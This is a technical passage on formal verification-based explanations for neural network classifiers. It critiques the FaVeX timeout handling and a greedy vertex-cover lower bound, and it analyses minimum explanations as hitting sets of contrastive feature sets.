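| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | verifier-optimal | 733.33 | 467.00 | 266.33 | 6,533 |

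The verifier-optimal runs were three to eight times as fast, and their explanations were less than 3% larger. The standard runs found no counterexamples, even though an image took more than seven hours on CNN-7 with CIFAR-10.

The small increase in size is surprising, because the new rule makes it hard to free anything after the first timeout. Every later call tries to free all the features from the call that timed out, plus at least one more, so it can succeed only if the verifier proves a set after failing on one of its subsets. On CNN-7 with digits, the standard pass kept about five fewer pixels, so it apparently also freed very little after its first timeout. With a good order, most of the removable features come before the first timeout.

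An early timeout can do much more harm when the order is bad. The next table repeats the heaviest-first run in which the verifier can't finish any proof while x7 is free. "Weight" is the total weight of the features that may vary in the call.

| Feature | Standard: weight | Result | Unknowns vary: weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x8 | 7 | counterexample | 7 | counterexample |
| x7 | 5 | unknown | 5 | unknown |
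| x6 | 3 | free | 8 | counterexample |
| x5 | 5 | free | 7 | counterexample |
| x4 | 6 | free | 6 | unknown |
| x3 | 7 | counterexample | 7 | counterexample |
| x2 | 7 | counterexample | 7 | counterexample |
| x1 | 7 | counterexample | 7 | counterexample |

The standard pass keeps five features, and the verifier-optimal pass keeps all eight. Because x7 still varies, it uses 5 of the 6.5 units in every later call.

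The published algorithm could also be easily improved. If a call succeeds after an earlier timeout, its proof covers the unknowns as well as the new feature, so all of them could be added to the invariants. The algorithm currently moves only the new feature and leaves the unknowns in the explanation.

### The definition and the paper's own example

The definition has three conditions. Let $R$ be the invariants, $C$ the counterfactuals and $U$ the unknowns. Let $\operatorname{ans}(S)$ be the verifier's answer when the features in $S$ may vary, with 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for unknown.

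1. $\operatorname{ans}(R) = 1$, and $\operatorname{ans}(R \cup \{j\}) \neq 1$ for every kept feature $j$.
2. $\operatorname{ans}(R \cup U) = 0$.
3. $\operatorname{ans}(R \cup U \cup \{i\}) = -1$ for every $i \in C$.

The first condition takes the place of minimality by requiring that the verifier fail to free any kept feature in addition to the invariants. According to a theorem in the paper, FaVeX always returns an explanation that meets the definition.

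The paper's own example contradicts this theorem. It uses the breast-tumour network from the previous section and tries the nine measurements in order.

| Measurement | Standard pass | Verifier-optimal pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | free | free |
| 6 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 7 | unknown | unknown |
| 8 | free | counterexample |
| 9 | unknown | counterexample |

In the standard pass, the verifier proves that measurements 1 to 5 and 8 can all be freed together. When the verifier-optimal pass reaches measurement 8, it has the same invariants, 1 to 5, but it also lets measurement 7 vary, finds a counterexample and keeps 8. The final explanation therefore violates the first condition, because it contains a feature that the verifier can free together with the invariants.

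The version De Palma and colleagues published at ECOOP 2026, a programming-languages conference, has the same example, definition and theorem as their preprint, so the theorem as stated is false. They write in the proof that the three conditions hold "by construction", but after the first timeout the search never tests a feature with only the invariants free, because every call also frees the unknowns.

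When the verifier times out, the explanation is still sufficient, because each time the search frees a feature, the proof covers all the freed features, including the new one. The measured times and counts are also unaffected. However, the explanation is not guaranteed to be subset-minimal, since the verifier might have been able to free another feature with more time.

Combining the two passes gives a better explanation than either pass alone. The counterexample for measurement 8 changes only measurements 1 to 5, 7 and 8. Since 1 to 5 and 8 can provably be free, this counterexample certifies measurement 7. The explanation {6, 7, 9} then has two certified features and one undecided, while the standard pass alone certified only measurement 6. This explanation also meets all three conditions, with 6 and 7 as counterfactuals and 9 as the unknown, as long as the verifier finds the counterexamples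 that are known to exist.

Measurement 8 can be removed from the explanation, and once it is free, measurement 7 has to stay. This reverses the ranking by De Palma and colleagues, who call 8 more important than 7 because 8 has a counterexample, while the result for 7 is unknown.

The second condition has a smaller flaw. If there are no unknowns, $R \cup U$ equals $R$, so the first condition requires a proof for this set while the second requires an unknown result, and no explanation can meet both. This contradicts the paper's claim that the definition reduces to ordinary minimality for a complete verifier. Applying the second condition only when there are unknowns would fix this.

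One way to deal with the first condition is to drop the requirement that no kept feature can be freed, which would leave a weaker definition that fits what the algorithm does. The other is to add a final pass that tests every kept feature with the unknowns fixed and updates the three groups whenever it frees one. That pass would repeat many of the calls that made the standard runs slow. On CNN-7 with digits, it might take hours and free only about five pixels, so the weaker definition is probably more practical.

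### What a counterexample with unknowns shows

A counterexample that changes unknown features proves only that, if all the invariants are free, the tested feature or at least one of the unknowns must stay fixed. The tested feature may be unnecessary when the unknowns are fixed. In the heaviest-first table, for example, x6 has a counterexample only because x7 varies too. With x7 fixed, x4, x5 and x6 can all be free.

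On CNN-7 with digits, the two passes make the same calls until the first timeout, and the standard pass found no counterexamples. Apart from chance differences between runs, the other pass's 207 counterexamples must therefore all come from calls in which unknown pixels could vary, so the labels alone don't certify any of those pixels.

Some of the pixels may still be necessary, and a quick check can identify some of them. For each counterexample, one can reset the unknown pixels to their original values and evaluate the network once. If the decision still differs from the original, the check certifies that the counterexample's pixel is necessary. Otherwise, that pixel remains undecided. De Palma and colleagues don't report such a check.

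The paper argues that the counterexamples make an explanation more informative because they show a small part of the image where a change can alter the prediction. On one handwritten digit, the counterfactual pixels suggest how it could turn into another digit. This helps show where the network is vulnerable, even if some of those pixels could be left out of the explanation.

The number of counterexamples also depends on how the search looks for them. On CNN-7 with digits and one fixed order, testing features one at a time kept 457.3 pixels and found counterexamples for 142.3. The full FaVeX system kept 456.7 and found counterexamples for 207.3, mostly because of its attack from the previous end point. The limit on stored leaves also seems to affect the number of counterexamples, which fell from 207.3 to 186.3 when the limit was raised from 25 to 500, while the explanation size changed by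 less than one pixel.

More counterexamples don't always mean a better explanation. Of the four feature orders on this network, α-FaVeX found the most, 234.7, but also gave the longest explanations.

### What to report about a run with timeouts

A report should give the numbers of certified and undecided features separately, since the total doesn't show how far the explanation might be from minimal. If unknown features could vary, the report should state this and separately count the counterexamples that still work after those features return to their original values. Features that the search never reached count as undecided.

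It should also state the time limit for a single feature, for a batch and for the whole run, along with the hardware, because a faster machine does more work in the same time. A limit on the number of cases the verifier may examine, which De Palma and colleagues mention as an alternative to a time limit, would make runs easier to reproduce.

A complete description also includes the verifier, its settings and the feature order, because each can change both the explanation and the labels. For CNN-7 on digits, a report could read: "We averaged results over three images of 784 pixels each, with ε = 0.25. The explanations kept 456.7 pixels. Of these, 207.3 have a counterexample that may also change unknown pixels, and 249.3 are unknown. We did not check necessity with the unknown pixels fixed. We used the OVAL verifier with α-β-CROWN bounds and the FaVeX-IBP order on one GPU, with limits of 60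 seconds per pixel and 6 per batch."

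## Bounding the size of the smallest explanation

A subset-minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one. In the eight-feature example, testing the features in one order gives an explanation with three features, while another order gives one with six, and the six-feature result doesn't show that three would be enough. To judge an explanation's size, we need to prove a lower bound $L$ on the number of features in any sufficient set. An explanation with $U$ features is then at most $U/L$ times as large as the smallest one.

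### Why the minimum is harder to find

Deletion finds a subset-minimal explanation with one verifier call per feature. Finding a minimum explanation, which has the fewest features possible, involves determining whether some set of at most $k$ features preserves the decision under every allowed change to the other features. Even a correctly guessed set needs a verifier call to confirm it.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that for ReLU networks with binary features, this question is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, meaning that no problem in that class is harder. The class contains the problems that would be in NP if NP questions could be answered instantly. Checking one given set is only coNP-complete, the same complexity as a single verifier call. For a single linear unit, as in the eight-feature example, a minimum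 explanation can be found in polynomial time.

Restricting a network's structure doesn't necessarily make its smallest explanation easier to find. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose score is the sum of the outputs of smaller networks, each reading only a few features. Finding the smallest explanation stays $\Sigma_2^p$-hard even when each smaller network reads at most a fixed number of features. Under the usual complexity assumptions, no method can then find it with a polynomial number of verifier calls.

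*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) shows that even approximating the minimum size for $n$ features within a factor of $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, for any small positive $\varepsilon$. This rules out a good guarantee for all networks and inputs, but one can still prove a good bound for a particular image, which is enough to judge one explanation.

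### Explanations as hitting sets

A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. The first section showed that every sufficient set hits every contrastive set, meaning every set of features whose variation alone can change the decision. The converse also holds, so the two descriptions are equivalent:

$$E \text{ is sufficient} \iff E \cap C \neq \emptyset \text{ for every contrastive set } C.$$

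To prove the converse, suppose $E$ isn't sufficient. Then some input in $D_{F \setminus E}$ changes the decision, so $F \setminus E$ is a contrastive set, and $E$ contains none of its features.

A minimal explanation is therefore a minimal hitting set of the contrastive sets, and a minimum explanation is a minimum hitting set. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) attributes this duality to a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and others, and *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) extends it to inputs with missing values.

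Only the minimal contrastive sets matter, because a set that hits all of them also hits every other contrastive set. In the eight-feature example, a set is contrastive when its weights sum to more than 6.5, and 16 of these sets are minimal.

| Size | Minimal contrastive sets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {x8} | 1 |
| 2 | {x5, x7} and {x6, x7} | 2 |
| 3 | x7 with any two of x1 to x4 | 6 |
| 4 | x5 and x6 with any two of x1 to x4 | 6 |
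| 5 | {x1, x2, x3, x4, x6} | 1 |

The explanation {x6, x7, x8} hits all 16 contrastive sets. Even an incomplete collection of contrastive sets gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation, because every explanation must hit every set in the collection.

### The exact method and why it stalls

Ignatiev and colleagues used the duality to compute minimum explanations without first listing all the contrastive sets. Their method starts with an empty collection Γ and repeats three steps.

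1. Compute a minimum hitting set $h$ of Γ.
2. Ask the verifier whether $h$ is sufficient, with every other feature free.
3. If the verifier finds a proof, return $h$. If it finds a counterexample, add the set of features that the counterexample changes to Γ.

Every explanation hits all the sets in Γ, so none can be smaller than $h$. Once $h$ is sufficient, it is therefore a minimum explanation. Each counterexample adds to Γ a set containing no member of $h$, so the same $h$ can't come up again.

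The number of rounds depends on how many features each counterexample changes. Suppose every counterexample in the eight-feature example sets every free feature to 0. The new set then contains every feature outside $h$ and rules out only $h$ and its subsets. The method has to reject the empty set, all 8 single features and all 28 pairs before it tries any of the 56 sets of three. It therefore makes between 38 and 93 verifier calls, compared with 8 for deletion.

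Smaller sets rule out many more candidates. One can shrink the set by restoring changed features to their original values, one at a time, as long as the decision remains different. Each attempt takes one evaluation of the network. Here is a run that restores features in the order x1 to x8:

| Call | Hitting set tested | Result, after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | {x8} |
| 2 | {x8} | {x6, x7} |
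| 3 | {x7, x8} | {x3, x4, x5, x6} |
| 4 | {x6, x8} | {x5, x7} |
| 5 | {x6, x7, x8} | proof |

This run takes five calls to find the smallest explanation and prove that it is the smallest, partly by luck. Five different sets of three features hit the first four contrastive sets, and the run happened to pick the only one that is sufficient.

The method runs into several difficulties on larger networks. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard and gets slower as Γ grows, and the number of contrastive sets can be exponential. Each verifier call also frees almost every feature, starting with the first. Early calls tend to end quickly, but in counterexamples that change hundreds of pixels and provide little information. Later calls approach the boundary where the verifier is slowest.

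In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) tried the method on networks that classify the sentiment of short texts, with words as features. The method often had trouble converging, especially when each word could vary widely, so they generated batches of attacks that change only a few words. This reduced the number of verifier calls and the size of the sets to hit. They also tried a branch-and-bound search for the largest set of words that can be free. With these changes they obtained minimum explanations for texts of up to 100 words, which is still far fewer features than a digit image has.

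Ignatiev and colleagues' exact method finished on nine tabular datasets with smaller inputs. On these, the average minimal explanation was between 2% and 32% longer than the average minimum one. The gap was smallest on a dataset about types of glass (7.82 features against 7.68) and largest on congressional votes (4.56 against 3.46).

If a run has to stop early, the size of the last $h$ is still a valid lower bound. If the hitting-set solver itself stops early, use the lower bound it has proved, because the best hitting set it has found may be too large to give a valid bound.

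### Bounding from both sides

Bassan and Katz avoid the general hitting-set problem by using only contrastive sets of one or two features. Their system runs two threads. One searches for a minimal explanation in the usual way, and the size of its current sufficient set is the upper bound $U$. The other thread frees each feature alone and records those that can change the decision, the contrastive singletons $S$. It then frees every pair of the remaining features and records the contrastive pairs $P$. The lower bound is

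$$L = |S| + \operatorname{MVC}(P),$$

where MVC is the size of a minimum vertex cover. The name comes from graphs. If each feature is a point and each contrastive pair a line between two points, a vertex cover is a set of points that touches every line.

Every explanation contains all of $S$, because it must include a member of each singleton and a singleton has only one. It also contains at least one member of each pair in $P$, so its features outside $S$ include a vertex cover of $P$. No pair in $P$ contains a feature from $S$, so the sum counts no feature twice.

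In the eight-feature example, x8 is the only singleton, and the pairs are {x6, x7} and {x5, x7}. Feature x7 alone covers both pairs, so the lower bound is 2. The explanation {x6, x7, x8} has three features, which gives a ratio of 1.5. The true ratio is 1, but singletons and pairs can't give a lower bound above 2, because {x7, x8} hits them all.

The bound takes 8 calls for the singletons and 21 for the pairs, compared with eight for the explanation itself. On a digit image, the difference is much greater:

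$$784 \text{ singletons}, \qquad \binom{784}{2} = 306{,}936 \text{ pairs}, \qquad \binom{784}{3} = 80{,}007{,}984 \text{ triples}.$$

Each pair query is fairly easy because it has only two free features. Wu, Wu and Barrett measured an average of 0.013 seconds per check on a small digit network. But even at that speed, checking all the pairs would take more than an hour.

One can avoid many of these calls. A proof from the main search rules out every pair inside its free set, so once 600 of the 784 pixels are free, 179,700 pairs need no call. For singletons, the feature ranking in FaVeX already computes a lower bound on the predicted class's lead when one feature varies, and a feature with a positive bound can't be a singleton. Most importantly, only counterexamples can raise the lower bound on the explanation's size, so one could search for pairs with fast attacks and never call the verifier.

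### Skipping calls in the main search

The contrastive sets also save the first thread verifier calls. A known singleton has to stay in every explanation, so the search keeps it without a call. When the search frees one member of a known pair, it can immediately keep the other.

With x8 and both pairs known in advance, the lightest-first pass takes six calls instead of eight. It frees x1 to x5. Because {x5, x7} is contrastive, freeing x5 means x7 must stay fixed, so only x6 still needs a call. The heaviest-first pass takes five calls, because freeing x7 means both x5 and x6 must stay fixed.

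The rule extends to larger contrastive sets. If all but one of the features in a known contrastive set are free, the last one has to stay in the explanation. A batch search can also use this rule. Any batch that would complete a known contrastive set will fail, so the search can split it without testing it.

Finding all the pairs just to skip calls isn't worthwhile, since in the example it takes 29 calls to save two or three. Finding singletons is more useful, because each takes one easy query and can replace a much harder one late in the pass. Singletons help most on images where the network is unsure, which tend to have many of them.

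### The greedy cover is not a lower bound

Finding a minimum vertex cover is NP-hard, although solvers often find one. For large inputs, Bassan and Katz suggest a fast greedy algorithm, which they used in all their experiments. It picks a pair with neither feature in the cover, adds both features, and repeats until no such pair is left.

The pairs it picks share no features. If it picks $M$ of them, every vertex cover needs at least $M$ features, one from each, and the greedy cover has $2M$:

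$$M \le \operatorname{MVC}(P) \le 2M.$$

The greedy cover is thus at most twice as large as necessary, so it is a good approximation from above. However, $2M$ can exceed the true value, so it is not a valid lower bound.

Suppose three features a, b and c have weights 5, 3 and 2, the original score is 5.5, and freeing a feature can lower the score by that feature's weight. Freeing any single feature can't change the decision. Freeing {a, b} or {a, c}, with total weights 8 and 7, can change it, but freeing {b, c}, with total weight 5, can't. Fixing only a is therefore sufficient, so the smallest explanation has size 1. The greedy algorithm picks one of the two pairs that can change the decision and returns both its features, so it gives a lower bound of 2, which is larger than the true minimum.

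The error can make an explanation appear to be minimum when it is not. The set {b, c} is also a minimal explanation, because a can be free alone but not together with b or c. Dividing its size by the greedy value gives 2/2 = 1, which would imply that {b, c} is a minimum explanation, although it is twice the size of the smallest one.

The correct number is $M$, the number of pairs the algorithm picked, which is half the size of its cover. In the eight-feature example, one singleton plus a greedy cover of two features gives 3. This happens to be the true minimum, but the run only proves a bound of 2.

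The paper's appendix doesn't correct the mistake. It again uses a greedy cover for bundles, so the same caution applies to the bundle ratios. It also extends the bound to larger contrastive sets by computing a separate minimum hitting set for each size and adding the results. According to the paper, the sum equals the size of the minimum explanation once all sizes are included.

The eight-feature example contradicts this. For each of the five sizes, one feature hits all the minimal contrastive sets of that size, so the sum is 5, while the minimum is 3. The sum counts x7 twice, once for the pairs and once for the triples. Starting from pairs that contain no singletons avoids double counting at the first step, but it can still happen at later steps. A correct extension computes one hitting set for all the sizes together.

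### The ratios after one hour

Bassan and Katz report an average ratio of 1.61 on MNIST and 1.19 on Fashion-MNIST, with a limit of one hour per image. Most MNIST runs didn't finish in that time, so their upper bound was often the size of an explanation that the search was still shrinking.

If the experiment used the full greedy cover, as the paper describes, these ratios are not proven. With $s$ singletons and $M$ picked pairs, the reported ratio is $U/(s + 2M)$ and the valid one is $U/(s + M)$, which is at most twice as large. The valid averages are therefore at most 3.22 and 2.38.

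The true correction may be much smaller, since it affects only the pairs. Bassan and Katz describe a steep early rise in the lower bound while the system was finding singletons, followed by slow progress on pairs. If singletons account for most of the bound, the ratios hardly change, but the paper doesn't give separate counts for singletons and pairs.

The low-confidence images in this experiment also favoured the method. On images that the network classifies confidently, it would probably prove much less.

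### Bounds under timeouts

Both bounds remain valid when verifier calls time out. The current explanation is still sufficient, so its size is still an upper bound. Counterexamples found by other calls also remain valid. A call that returns unknown only leaves one set out of the collection, which can lower the size of the minimum hitting set but not raise it, so that size is still a lower bound.

Later calls can make up for a missing singleton. If the call on x8 times out, x8 stays among the features to pair up, and every pair that contains it is contrastive. The only minimum cover of those pairs and the two pairs that contain x7 is {x7, x8}, so the lower bound is still 2.

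A lower bound requires only contrastive sets, so it can also use counterexamples from runs in which unknown features could vary. The features changed in such a counterexample form a contrastive set, even though the counterexample doesn't certify the feature under test.

### A bound without further verifier calls

A finished search has already produced a counterexample for each certified feature, and these are enough for a lower bound of their own. If $C_1, \dots, C_t$ are contrastive sets and no two of them share a feature, every explanation contains a different feature from each, so

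$$|E| \ge t.$$

The number of picked pairs $M$ is a special case. The sets can have any size, and one can get them from the saved counterexamples by shrinking:

1. Take a counterexample and list the features it changes.
2. Restore these features one at a time, starting with those that already belong to an accepted set. Undo a restoration if it brings back the original decision.
3. Accept the remaining set if it shares no feature with the sets accepted so far.

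In the eight-feature example, the lightest-first pass frees x1 to x5 and keeps the other three. Suppose its counterexamples set every free feature to 0.

| Counterexample for | Features changed | Features restored | Contrastive set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x8 | x1 to x5, x8 | x1 to x5 | {x8} | −0.5 |
| x7 | x1 to x5, x7 | x1 to x4 | {x5, x7} | −0.5 |
| x6 | x1 to x6 | x5 | {x1, x2, x3, x4, x6} | −0.5 |

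The three sets are disjoint, so every explanation has at least three features, and {x6, x7, x8} is a minimum explanation. This proof takes at most 18 network evaluations and no verifier calls, whereas using singletons and pairs took 29 verifier calls and proved a lower bound of only 2.

If every call in a pass returns an answer, each counterexample changes exactly one feature of the final explanation, the one under test. Two shrunken sets can therefore overlap only in free features. Feature x8 can change the decision without any free weight, x7 needs 2 units of it, and x6 needs 4, so together they use all six units.

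The six-feature explanation {x1, x2, x3, x5, x6, x8} leaves only x4 and x7 free. Apart from x8, each of its features needs x7 to change the decision. At most one of them can use x7, so the bound is 2. But a lower bound from either run holds for every explanation of the same input, so the bound of 3 from the first run shows that the second run's six-feature explanation is at most twice as long as necessary. In this example, it is exactly twice as long.

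Disjoint sets can miss part of what the counterexamples prove. If three features weigh 3 each and the original score is 5.5, any two of them form a contrastive set. Two disjoint pairs would need four features, so the bound is 1, although every explanation needs two. A linear program can do better. It gives each feature $i$ a number $y_i \ge 0$ such that the numbers in every contrastive set found sum to at least 1, and minimizes the total. The minimum here is 1.5, with each feature at ½, and because sizes are whole numbers, one can round this up to 2. For any collection of contrastive sets,

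$$t \;\le\; \text{linear program} \;\le\; \text{minimum hitting set} \;\le\; \text{minimum explanation}.$$

The linear program takes polynomial time, and the minimum hitting set of the collection gives the best bound if a solver can finish it.

Large contrastive sets limit both of the bounds that are faster to compute. If every set has at least $q$ features, setting each $y_i$ to $1/q$ satisfies all the conditions, so neither bound can exceed $m/q$ before rounding. With 784 pixels and at least 20 pixels per set, the limit is about 39. Proving that a 180-pixel explanation is a minimum would require 180 disjoint sets, which could contain at most about 4.4 pixels on average. The method should therefore work best where changing a few pixels can change the decision, and prove little at a small ε or on images the network classifies confidently. Nobody seems to have measured how tight such bounds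 are on real networks.

### Lower bounds published since 2025

Recent work has made the most progress on models with simpler structure. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gives a method for finding minimum explanations of neural additive models, where each feature passes through its own small network and the score is the sum. According to Refaeli and colleagues, the method needs only a linear number of verifier calls. Because the features don't interact, one can rank them by the maximum amount each can lower the score and free them starting with the smallest, as in the eight-feature example. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) uses an integer program to find minimum explanations for linear models that may decline to answer.

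Refaeli and colleagues extend the additive case to models with interactions. When few interactions overlap, their method finds the minimum exactly. For other models, they replace sufficiency with a stricter condition, under which a free feature may take different values in different parts of the network.

In their example, one part depends on features 1 and 2 and another on features 2 and 3. When feature 2 is freed, either part can be −2, but the other is then 3, so the total is always 1 and the decision doesn't change. The stricter condition allows both parts to be −2 at once, which gives a total of −4, so feature 2 has to stay in the explanation.

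The stricter condition makes the losses of the parts add up, so an integer program can choose the smallest set. The program's inputs are the losses, meaning how much each part can lower the score for each choice of free features. A verifier supplies lower and upper bounds on these losses. Using the lower bounds gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest set, and using the upper bounds gives an upper bound. If the two sizes agree, the program has found the smallest set that meets the stricter condition.

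Any set that meets the stricter condition is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, so the pessimistic size is an upper bound on the ordinary minimum. The optimistic size is not a valid lower bound, because a smaller set may be sufficient without meeting the stricter condition. The optimistic size therefore can't replace $L$ in the ratio $U/L$.

There seems to be no newer lower bound for general networks. In *Formal XAI*, a 2025 talk, Bassan still presented the two-thread scheme as the way to approximate a minimum explanation with a guarantee.
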